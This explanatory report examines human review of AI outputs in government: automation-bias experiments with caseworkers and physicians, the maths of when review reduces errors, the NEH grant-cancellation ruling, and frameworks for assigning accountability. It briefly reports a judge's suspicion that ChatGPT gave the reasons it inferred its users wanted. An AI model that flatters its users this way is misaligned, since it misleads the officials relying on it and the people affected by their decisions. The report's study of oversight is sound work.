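Agencies usually guard against AI errors by having a person review the output before it is used, such as a caseworker who approves the closure of a claim or a clinician who signs a draft note. This works only if the reviewer notices that an output is wrong and changes it. In experiments, trained professionals often fail to do so.

### What the rules ask of reviewers

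*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Another 14 emphasise that officials must keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but it generally means that the reviewer can overrule the system, understands how it works and considers all the other evidence.

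Green argues that none of these rules protects people reliably. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion doesn't help if officials use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and so detained more people. Green also thinks that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and lets them blame front-line staff for errors those staff could not have caught.

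Most of this evidence is about risk scores and computer matches, and it predates today's language models. Green cites an encouraging exception, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the errors in the county's risk scores. They presumably had details of the reported abuse or neglect to compare with the score.

### Why reviewers defer to a machine

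Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a reviewer follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a valid claim. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a caseworker may never look for the hospital letter because the summary does not mention it.

Several conditions seem to make the bias worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. People also defer more when they cannot easily check the output independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A caseworker who sees only a two-page summary has nothing to compare it with. Fluent writing may also worsen the bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,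 found no study that had tested this directly.

Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. A caseworker who reviews 40 recommendations a day will see two wrong ones a day if the tool errs 5% of the time, but only one every two and a half days if it errs 1% of the time. A long run of correct answers gives the caseworker good reason to trust the next one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment designed to build up such trust. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

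People do not always defer to machines. In two experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants showed no automation bias when other evidence contradicted an algorithm's prediction. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A reviewer who did this would add prejudice to the process while appearing to judge independently.

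*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many studies that found a strong effect used online workers, who are paid by the task and have little reason to check anything. That is a fair criticism of the older research. The experiments below used professionals, although nobody's benefits or health depended on their answers.

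### Experiments with wrong AI output

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like work in a benefits office. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers set how many of the suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

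Unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time on the questions that appeared with wrong suggestions. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on the easy questions, where accuracy fell by roughly two-thirds, although there were only four of these.

Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, they averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 49% for the control group. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they did not agree noticeably more often with the better chatbots. Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to look anything up, so the experiment shows how reviewers perform without independent evidence. Caseworkers who can consult the manual might do better.

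Training in AI does not solve the problem. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% chose to do, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only three of the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points.

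Unlike those two experiments, *EduPanel* (2026) measured how many errors reviewers spotted. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

Reviewers do better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were very common, and garbled speech is often easy to recognise. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced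 left it in. One error is too few to estimate a catch rate, but physicians are well placed to spot a false record of a patient's treatment.

### When review makes things worse

A reviewer's effect on accuracy depends on how many errors they correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Suppose an AI tool recommends outcomes for 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. If the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, 20 remain. If the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 19 errors. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 39.

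Now suppose a better model gets only 1% wrong, and the reviewer, who rarely sees an error, catches only 30%.

| In 1,000 claims | AI wrong in 5%, reviewer catches 60% | AI wrong in 1%, reviewer catches 30% | AI wrong in 1%, reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 19 | 20 | 20 |
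| Wrong after review | 39 | 27 | 24 |

With the better model, review raises the number of wrong decisions from ten to 27. The main cause is that the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the correct recommendations, which comes to about 20 claims because nearly all the recommendations are now correct. The last column shows that lower vigilance matters less, since a reviewer who still catches 60% of the model's errors leaves 24 wrong decisions.

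In general, if the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f, or equivalently e > f / (c + f).

If a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions, review reduces the total number of errors only when the AI is wrong more than 3.2% of the time. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors and still overturns 2% of the correct decisions, that threshold rises to 6.3%.

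The 2% figure may be optimistic. *EduPanel*'s experts disagreed with correct ratings five times as often, though disagreeing with a rating is a smaller step than changing a decision. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In it, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. The errors were the tool's own, not planted. Seeing the tool's answers raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

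The same counts can be used to measure how well the physicians reviewed the tool's answers. The study's figures imply that the tool was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those (34%). But they reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the tool was right (10%). Their final answers contained 128 errors, 36 more than if they had accepted every AI answer. The questions came from public test sets that the model might have seen in training, which could inflate its accuracy, and real patients are more complicated than exam questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three trials of AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment decisions, where physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

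This calculation doesn't by itself justify removing reviewers, because it counts every error equally, and wrongly stopping a disabled person's benefit is much worse than overpaying someone by a few pounds. If the reviewer's 30 corrections restore people's income and the 19 new errors are small overpayments, the review prevents far more harm than the fall from 50 errors to 39 suggests. An agency can therefore have people review every refusal and only a sample of approvals. When a reviewer wrongly overturned a recommendation, the agency would then usually lose the money, not the claimant.

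The calculation also depends on each claim having a right answer that can be found in the file. Whether someone can "reliably" prepare a meal is partly a matter of judgement, and the claimant may know something that isn't in the file. Green notes a widely held principle that government decisions should respond to a person's individual circumstances. A claimant can reasonably want a person to listen before the office takes away their income, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the machine.

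In a hearing, an official talks to the claimant and can learn about the missing hospital letter, whereas a reviewer usually rereads the material the AI has already processed. But many laws offer human intervention only after the decision, and only to people who ask for it. Green points out that many people don't know they can ask or lack the means to do so, and that the harm may continue while they wait.

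### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation have something to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to do this made them less likely to over-rely on the recommendation. Deciding first is one of the better-supported ways to improve review.

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the tool's is only a partial remedy. Chanda and colleagues had every physician do this, yet when the physician was right and the tool was wrong, the physician still abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. Physicians did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one of the tool's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. References can therefore mislead reviewers who open them, as well as those who don't. Sources also helped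 physicians accept correct advice, so removing them would lose that benefit.

At the benefits office, the caseworker would need to form a first view of the claim from the original documents, because a view based on the AI's summary is not independent. Reading the documents takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so the office might reserve this step for refusals and for claims where the evidence conflicts.

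### Warnings and explanations

Software can also flag recommendations that may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from three other language models' ratings. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

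The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they might make the same natural errors themselves. AI checkers are poor at noticing omissions, so in a benefits office they could give a green light to a summary that omits the hospital letter, which could do harm.

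According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of an AI's output reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task from scratch, but can increase it otherwise. A link to the exact line of a payslip makes checking that easy, but a persuasive paragraph about why a claimant is fit for work does not.

### Seeding known errors

An office can slip some recommendations it knows are wrong into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If a team catches 24 of 40 such errors, its catch rate is about 60%, with a plausible range of 45% to 74%. The office can then use this measured rate in the calculation above. It should also include correct recommendations in the test, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

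The experiments with planted errors show that the method can measure reviewers' vigilance. They did not test its more ambitious purpose, which is to keep reviewers alert over months of work. Planting errors regularly could plausibly do this, since it makes errors less rare. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. If they are all absurd payment figures, the office will learn little about whether caseworkers notice a description that understates someone's disability. The software must also remove each planted case before it can affect a real claim.

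### Measuring corrections

When a caseworker fixes an AI draft and files it, the record looks the same as one that needed no fixing. Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, argues that careful staff can compensate for a weak tool this way without the organisation noticing. He recommends logging serious corrections as near misses. Hopkins is a British public-sector practitioner arguing from experience, and he offers no trial showing that such logging reduces errors.

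Hospitals have shown that collecting this information is practical. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. In a short survey on 356 of the notes, they recorded inventions, omissions and other errors, and rated how much harm each could cause if left uncorrected. The project also measured how much of the text physicians edited, which is easier to collect but less precise because it counts changes of style along with corrections such as removing a false diagnosis.

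Corrections show only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, the office needs a second caseworker to decide a random sample of accepted claims from the original files, without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision.

### Sampling by risk

Reviewing fewer claims thoroughly can work better than reviewing all of them quickly. Suppose the office picks the 200 riskiest of its 1,000 claims, and these contain 25 of the 50 errors. With more time for each claim, reviewers catch 80% of those errors and still overturn 2% of the correct recommendations. The office ends up with about 34 wrong decisions, compared with 39 when someone quickly reviewed every claim. But if the 200 claims are no riskier than average, they contain only ten errors, and the office ends up with about 46 wrong decisions.

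These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on knowing which claims are risky. A model's own confidence doesn't reliably identify them. The office could reasonably start with long files, conflicting medical evidence and recommendations to refuse, then adjust the list as it logs corrections. It should also keep checking some claims at random, because otherwise it won't find errors in the groups it considers safe.

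A related method is to hide the AI's answer when the system is unsure, so the person has to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that the method also increases false negatives, where someone misses a real problem. An office using it would have to check whether caseworkers had begun to take a hidden answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

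### Time and authority to disagree

A reviewer with ten minutes for a 300-page file can check whether the summary reads well, but not whether it is complete. Evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance supports giving reviewers more time, though the language-model experiments described here did not compare short and long reviews. Even short drafts take time to check. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in AI-drafted replies can leave physicians with more editing. Agencies should subtract checking time when they calculate how much time AI drafting saves.

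Noticing an error also does little good if the reviewer then lets it through. *EduPanel*'s experts often disagreed with wrong ratings but rarely revised their own, even though nothing prevented them from doing so. A junior caseworker may face added pressure from a daily target and a manager who asks why the override rate is so high.

Evidence on whether authority to overrule AI helps reviewers catch errors is indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less of it. But Green found that most officials in high-stakes settings can already overrule the algorithm, and that many do so badly, so permission alone is not enough. An office can at least make rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it. If a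 caseworker can accept with one click but needs a written reason and a manager's signature to reject, the office will get more acceptances regardless of the recommendations' quality.

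## Whose decision is it when an official relied on AI?

A claimant who challenges a refusal will want to know who made it. When a benefits office uses AI, a caseworker clicks "accept", a manager has chosen the tool, a supplier has trained the model, and the letter may carry the name of an official who never saw the file. A US court had to decide a similar question in May 2026, in a case about humanities grants.

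### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. Congress gave the power to award the agency's grants to a chairperson, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The chairperson must normally hear from an expert council before awarding a grant. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled for them without a trial because there was no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the cancellations happened.

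In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The endowment's staff rated its recent grants' connection to DEI as high, medium, low or none. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, the cost-cutting group behind the Veterans Affairs contract tool, met the agency's leaders to take the review further. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and had listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants".

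Fox then looked for DEI in grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to it. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and explain why, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

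ChatGPT answered yes for a museum pavilion housing a whale skeleton, because the museum wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and an anthology of stories about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. McMahon suspected that the model was giving the reasons it inferred its users wanted. That is possible, but the words "at all" may explain many of these answers, because they meant that even a slight connection was enough for a yes.

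The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from email addresses outside the agency. McDonald had allowed them to use his name. One version of the letter, which mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, told recipients that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked their compliance.

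### Three grounds for the ruling

The judge found the cancellations unlawful on three separate grounds, and AI mattered more to some than to others.

| Ground | What the judge found | ChatGPT's part |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of legal authority | DOGE staff used a power that Congress had given to the chairperson | Minor, since they would have lacked the power even if they had read every application |
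| Viewpoint discrimination | Officials cancelled grants they associated with DEI or with the Biden administration | Labelled grants as DEI and supplied the reasons |
| Equal protection | Officials sorted grants by race, religion, sex and other protected traits | Cited those traits in its reasons, although the prompt did not mention them |

The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. But he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and his own email contradicted his testimony. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". The president's orders did not support the government's claim of authority, because an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld. In another case, the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory".

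Under the First Amendment, a new administration may choose lawful priorities for future funding. But the endowment's grants support private speech, and the government may not withdraw that support because it dislikes the view expressed. Officials had cancelled 1,057 grants for their supposed connection with DEI, and others because they dated from the Biden years. With a more accurate model, officials would not have cancelled the whale skeleton grant, but cancelling the remaining grants for their viewpoint would still have been unlawful, even if their labels were correct.

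McMahon based the equal protection finding on Fox's search words, ChatGPT's reasons and Fox's testimony. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT labelled the film DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race". US courts allow the government to classify people by race only when it has a compelling reason and does so as narrowly as possible. McMahon found that the government could not meet that test or any weaker one.

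### "The Government's chosen instrument"

According to McMahon, the government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. The passage she quoted from its brief is milder and describes ChatGPT as a way to bring out context and inform the reasons. She rejected the argument because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and neither Fox nor the government could point to any grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations.

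The government named McDonald as the decision-maker to show that the cancellations were authorised, but pointed to ChatGPT to answer the charge of viewpoint discrimination. Neither defence attributed the decision to the two men who had made it.

The ruling is strong authority that officials who choose a tool, write the question and adopt the answers without checking them cannot attribute the result to the machine. It offers much less guidance on an official who reviews an AI recommendation carefully and misses an error. It also leaves open what would happen if a model relied on race without the official noticing, because Fox noticed and approved.

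Judge McMahon did not decide whether an agency may use a chatbot to sort grants at all. Some of the plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how agencies make decisions. To rule on that claim, she might have had to decide whether a yes-or-no question with an undefined term is a rational basis for a decision. She left the claim undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it, and because the plaintiffs had already won the same remedy on other grounds.

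The remedy is also limited. The government must withdraw the cancellation letters and may not cancel the grants again on the same or similar grounds, but the order does not require it to pay the money immediately. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official roles, and nobody had to pay damages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant.

The case is now before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, which is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ChatGPT's own wording matters more to that claim than to the others. In August 2025, the plaintiffs had filed a separate appeal against an earlier order that dismissed some of their claims, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

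A similar case from California has already reached the Supreme Court. In that case, agencies had searched grant applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change" and cancelled researchers' funding, according to the researchers' lawyers. In November 2026 the Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which left in place a ruling that the cancellations probably violated the First Amendment, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. That does not mean the Court agreed with the ruling. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) describes the federal appeals courts as divided on such disputes, and notes that one of them lifted an injunction against the same presidential orders. The Second Circuit could still uphold all, some or none of the New York ruling.

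### Handing a power to someone else

Courts outside the United States similarly hold that when a legislature gives a power to one office, that office generally may not delegate it to another without permission. They apply the rule flexibly because a minister cannot personally make thousands of decisions. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that an official could requisition a factory on a minister's behalf, because the minister would answer to Parliament for what the official did.

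That reasoning is hard to apply to software. A minister can discipline an official or send them to explain a decision to a committee, but a language model has no duty to the minister, and its explanations of its own answers are unreliable.

An official can also give away a power while still signing the decisions made under it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a firm wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide its appeal, but his policy was to refuse permission whenever the agriculture minister objected. An English judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made it.

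A benefits office that refused every claim its model recommended refusing would be in a similar position. Taking advice from a model is different, provided the official considers each case and can depart from the advice. Court records could help show which happened. If caseworkers had accepted 5,000 recommendations in a row, spending 20 seconds on each, the office would struggle to persuade a judge that the caseworkers had made the decisions themselves.

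### Giving the real reasons

Many legal systems require officials to give reasons for at least some decisions, so that the people affected can challenge those decisions and courts can review them. The reasons must also be the real ones. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. McMahon relied on that ruling, which calls for "genuine justifications for important decisions".

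In the humanities case, the government at first produced 27 documents as the full record of the cancellations. None explained how the grants were chosen, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. She found that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete.

AI makes it easier to give reasons that are not genuine, because a language model can write a plausible case for almost any outcome. Suppose a caseworker refuses a claim on a hunch and then asks a model to draft the explanation. The letter might cite the right rule and the right page of the file and still hide the real reason. Checking the letter against the file would not reveal this, but the prompt might if the caseworker asked only for reasons to refuse.

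### Does a decision need a human mind?

In 2018, the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a letter can contain a decision if no official has made up their mind. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a taxpayer had asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debt. An officer entered some details into a computer template and did not check the letter it produced before it went out. The letter appeared to say that he could settle the debt, including interest, if he paid about A$839,000 by a set date. He paid on time, but the tax office later demanded the interest.

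Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter looked like an outward expression, but no official had concluded that the interest should be waived, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, warning that the legal meaning of a decision had to keep up with automation and that agencies should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to what its author had been thinking.

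Kerr's worry is more serious now that an AI agent can write and send a letter itself. If an agent wrongly promised a claimant arrears, the office might say that nobody had decided to pay them. If the agent stopped a payment, the claimant might struggle to show that there was a decision to appeal, although they could still argue that the office had no lawful basis for withholding the money.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by attributing a computer's decisions to a particular official. Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. This gives the claimant someone to appeal against, even if no person has considered the claim.

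Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that Green had identified, which was to have a person click "approve". A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender would not be able to give one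 and Schufa would not have to.

The judgment concerned a private credit score, so applying it to a government's own AI tool means extending its reasoning. But a recommendation that caseworkers almost always follow has much the same effect as a score that a lender almost always follows. An agency in the EU would be unwise to assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because an official clicks to approve each recommendation.

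*Pintarich* and the Schufa judgment give "decision" different meanings because the Australian judges asked whether a power had been used, while the European judges asked when a person needs protection from automation. An AI output could therefore count as a decision in one jurisdiction but not the other. For someone who has lost a benefit, whether the law lets them challenge the output may matter more than whether it is called a decision.

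### How the blame goes astray

Even when one office is legally responsible, people may blame the wrong person. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described one reason in 1980, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued that officials can still answer for what they personally contributed.

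In the humanities grant cancellations, agency staff rated the grants, Fox wrote the prompt, a company supplied the model, and McDonald let his name be used. The judge could still identify Fox and Cavanaugh as the decision-makers, because emails and sworn testimony showed what each person had done. But this took a year of litigation, which someone refused a single benefit could rarely afford.

Blame can also fall on the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human operator's expense. One example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the startled crew lost control. Much of the blame went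 to the pilots, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over Horizon's false balances fit this description well, because they could not inspect or repair the system. A caseworker who has ten minutes to approve a summary of a 300-page file could end up in the same position. Elish's case studies show how the pattern arises but not how common it is. The idea fits poorly where the person had real control. Some of the officials suspended after invented citations were found may have had that control, because anyone can try to open a reference.

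Officials can also move blame the other way, onto the machine. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that blaming the computer was becoming a barrier to accountability. Generative AI makes that excuse more tempting because a chatbot appears to have its own judgement. In the humanities case, saying "the AI decided" would have hidden that Fox wrote the question.

The judge's reasoning helps avoid both kinds of misplaced blame because it depends on who controlled the process. Fox chose the tool, set the test and adopted the answers, whereas a caseworker using an approved tool usually only adopts the answers. A court could therefore treat a bad refusal as the agency's decision and require the agency to correct it, without blaming the caseworker personally. Whether the caseworker deserves blame depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to reach a different answer.

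### Could AI make officials easier to scrutinise?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make government easier to hold to account. Agencies need expertise for complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. In response, the law now requires more records and procedures, which are also hard to follow. For example, a recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle air pollution changed only one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

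AI could lower the cost of understanding such a decision. A court or an affected citizen could use a model to search a huge record, put technical passages into plain language and find the assumptions behind a conclusion. Caputo wants outsiders to be able to see both why an agency acted and who was responsible, and proposes three changes to the law:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system used in a decision, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
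- A large enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would require a new legal process.
- Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards.

The humanities case gives this view some support. Fox's spreadsheet preserved ChatGPT's reasons for each grant, so the judge could read why ChatGPT had labelled a whale skeleton as DEI. An official who had skimmed the same descriptions and crossed out the ones he disliked might have left no reasons. The saved prompt was also better evidence than anyone's memory of it would have been.

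But ChatGPT's reasons were not a record of what Fox thought. Without lawyers questioning him under oath, the court would not have learned that he agreed with them. An audit might not have exposed the main problems either. A test of ChatGPT's accuracy could have shown that it was poor at recognising DEI, and DOGE could have fixed this with a clear definition and a better prompt. But the cancellations would still have discriminated by viewpoint, and DOGE would still have lacked the power to make them. If courts gave weight to audits, they would still have to ask whether the agency was allowed to do the task, even when the technical result was good.

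A model that helps a judge search a record is also limited by what the record contains. If the plaintiffs had used one on the government's first 27 documents, it could have summarised them perfectly and found no sign of ChatGPT. The prompt came to light only after the judge ordered the government to search again.

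## How can an agency assign responsibility before something goes wrong?

Lawyers needed a year of litigation to establish who had actually cancelled the humanities grants. An agency can settle much of this in advance by deciding who will be responsible for what.

Suppose the benefits office uses separate AI agents for evidence, payments and letters, and the payments agent wrongly stops a family's benefit of £250 a week. Somebody has to restore the money, keep the agent from doing the same to other families and find out why it happened. Unless the office has already named people to do these jobs, the family may spend weeks going from one team to another.

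### Four roles

The decision owner has legal power over the family's benefit and must correct any mistake. The system owner sets the agent's permissions, tests it, monitors it and can switch it off. The supplier provides the model or the software around it, and answers to the office under a contract. The reviewer checks individual outputs, for example by approving a proposal to stop the benefit.

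One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a caseworker who has delegated power over the claim and approves the stop is both reviewer and decision owner. A reviewer without that power can't make the decision lawful by approving it.

Agencies also get into trouble when they give one role's work to another. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, left clinicians to judge its chat tools' error rates. The clinicians were reviewers, and judging error rates is a system owner's job.

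### Rules in Australia, Canada and the UK

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* binds Australia's federal departments and many other federal bodies. Its current version took effect on 15 December 2025. The agency's *Standard for accountability* requires every AI use the policy covers to have an "accountable use case owner", who assesses its impact and monitors it. This person is a system owner, and the role gives them no power over a family's claim.

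The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published in June 2026, comes closer to requiring a decision owner. Departments "must" assign human accountability for AI agents' decisions, and the agency suggests including decisions that an agent makes autonomously over several steps. But the "must" has little force, because the addendum is "best practice guidance" and extends a technical standard that the binding policy only encourages departments to use. When departments register an AI use, they have to record whether they applied the standard, but they may answer "not applied".

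Canada's main rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, is binding on federal departments, with some exceptions. It applies even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone approve the system's output. Before an amendment in June 2025, the directive made the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior executive, responsible unless the department's head named someone else. The amendment strengthened senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

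The Government of Canada also has an optional *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which states that accountability "always ultimately rests with the designated human owner", even when the agent acts alone within its permissions. The guide recommends pausing an agent when its ownership is unclear or when its owner leaves without handing it to someone else.

The UK relies mostly on guidance, which departments apply for themselves. Central government bodies must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions, according to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), but publishing a record does not make anyone responsible for a claim. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) prompts project teams to ask whether they have identified someone "ultimately accountable for the AI solution and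 its outputs", but a team that answers no can still carry on.

The Canadian entries in the table follow the directive's text from before the amendment.

| | Australia | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | A human accountable for agents' decisions (addendum) | A human must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Left to departments |
| System owner | Accountable use case owner (policy) | Senior executive in charge of the programme | A person accountable for the tool and its outputs (toolkit) |
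| Supplier | Department defines accountability with outside systems (addendum) | Government can test the software and let outsiders audit it | Team checks contract terms and how to settle disputes (toolkit) |
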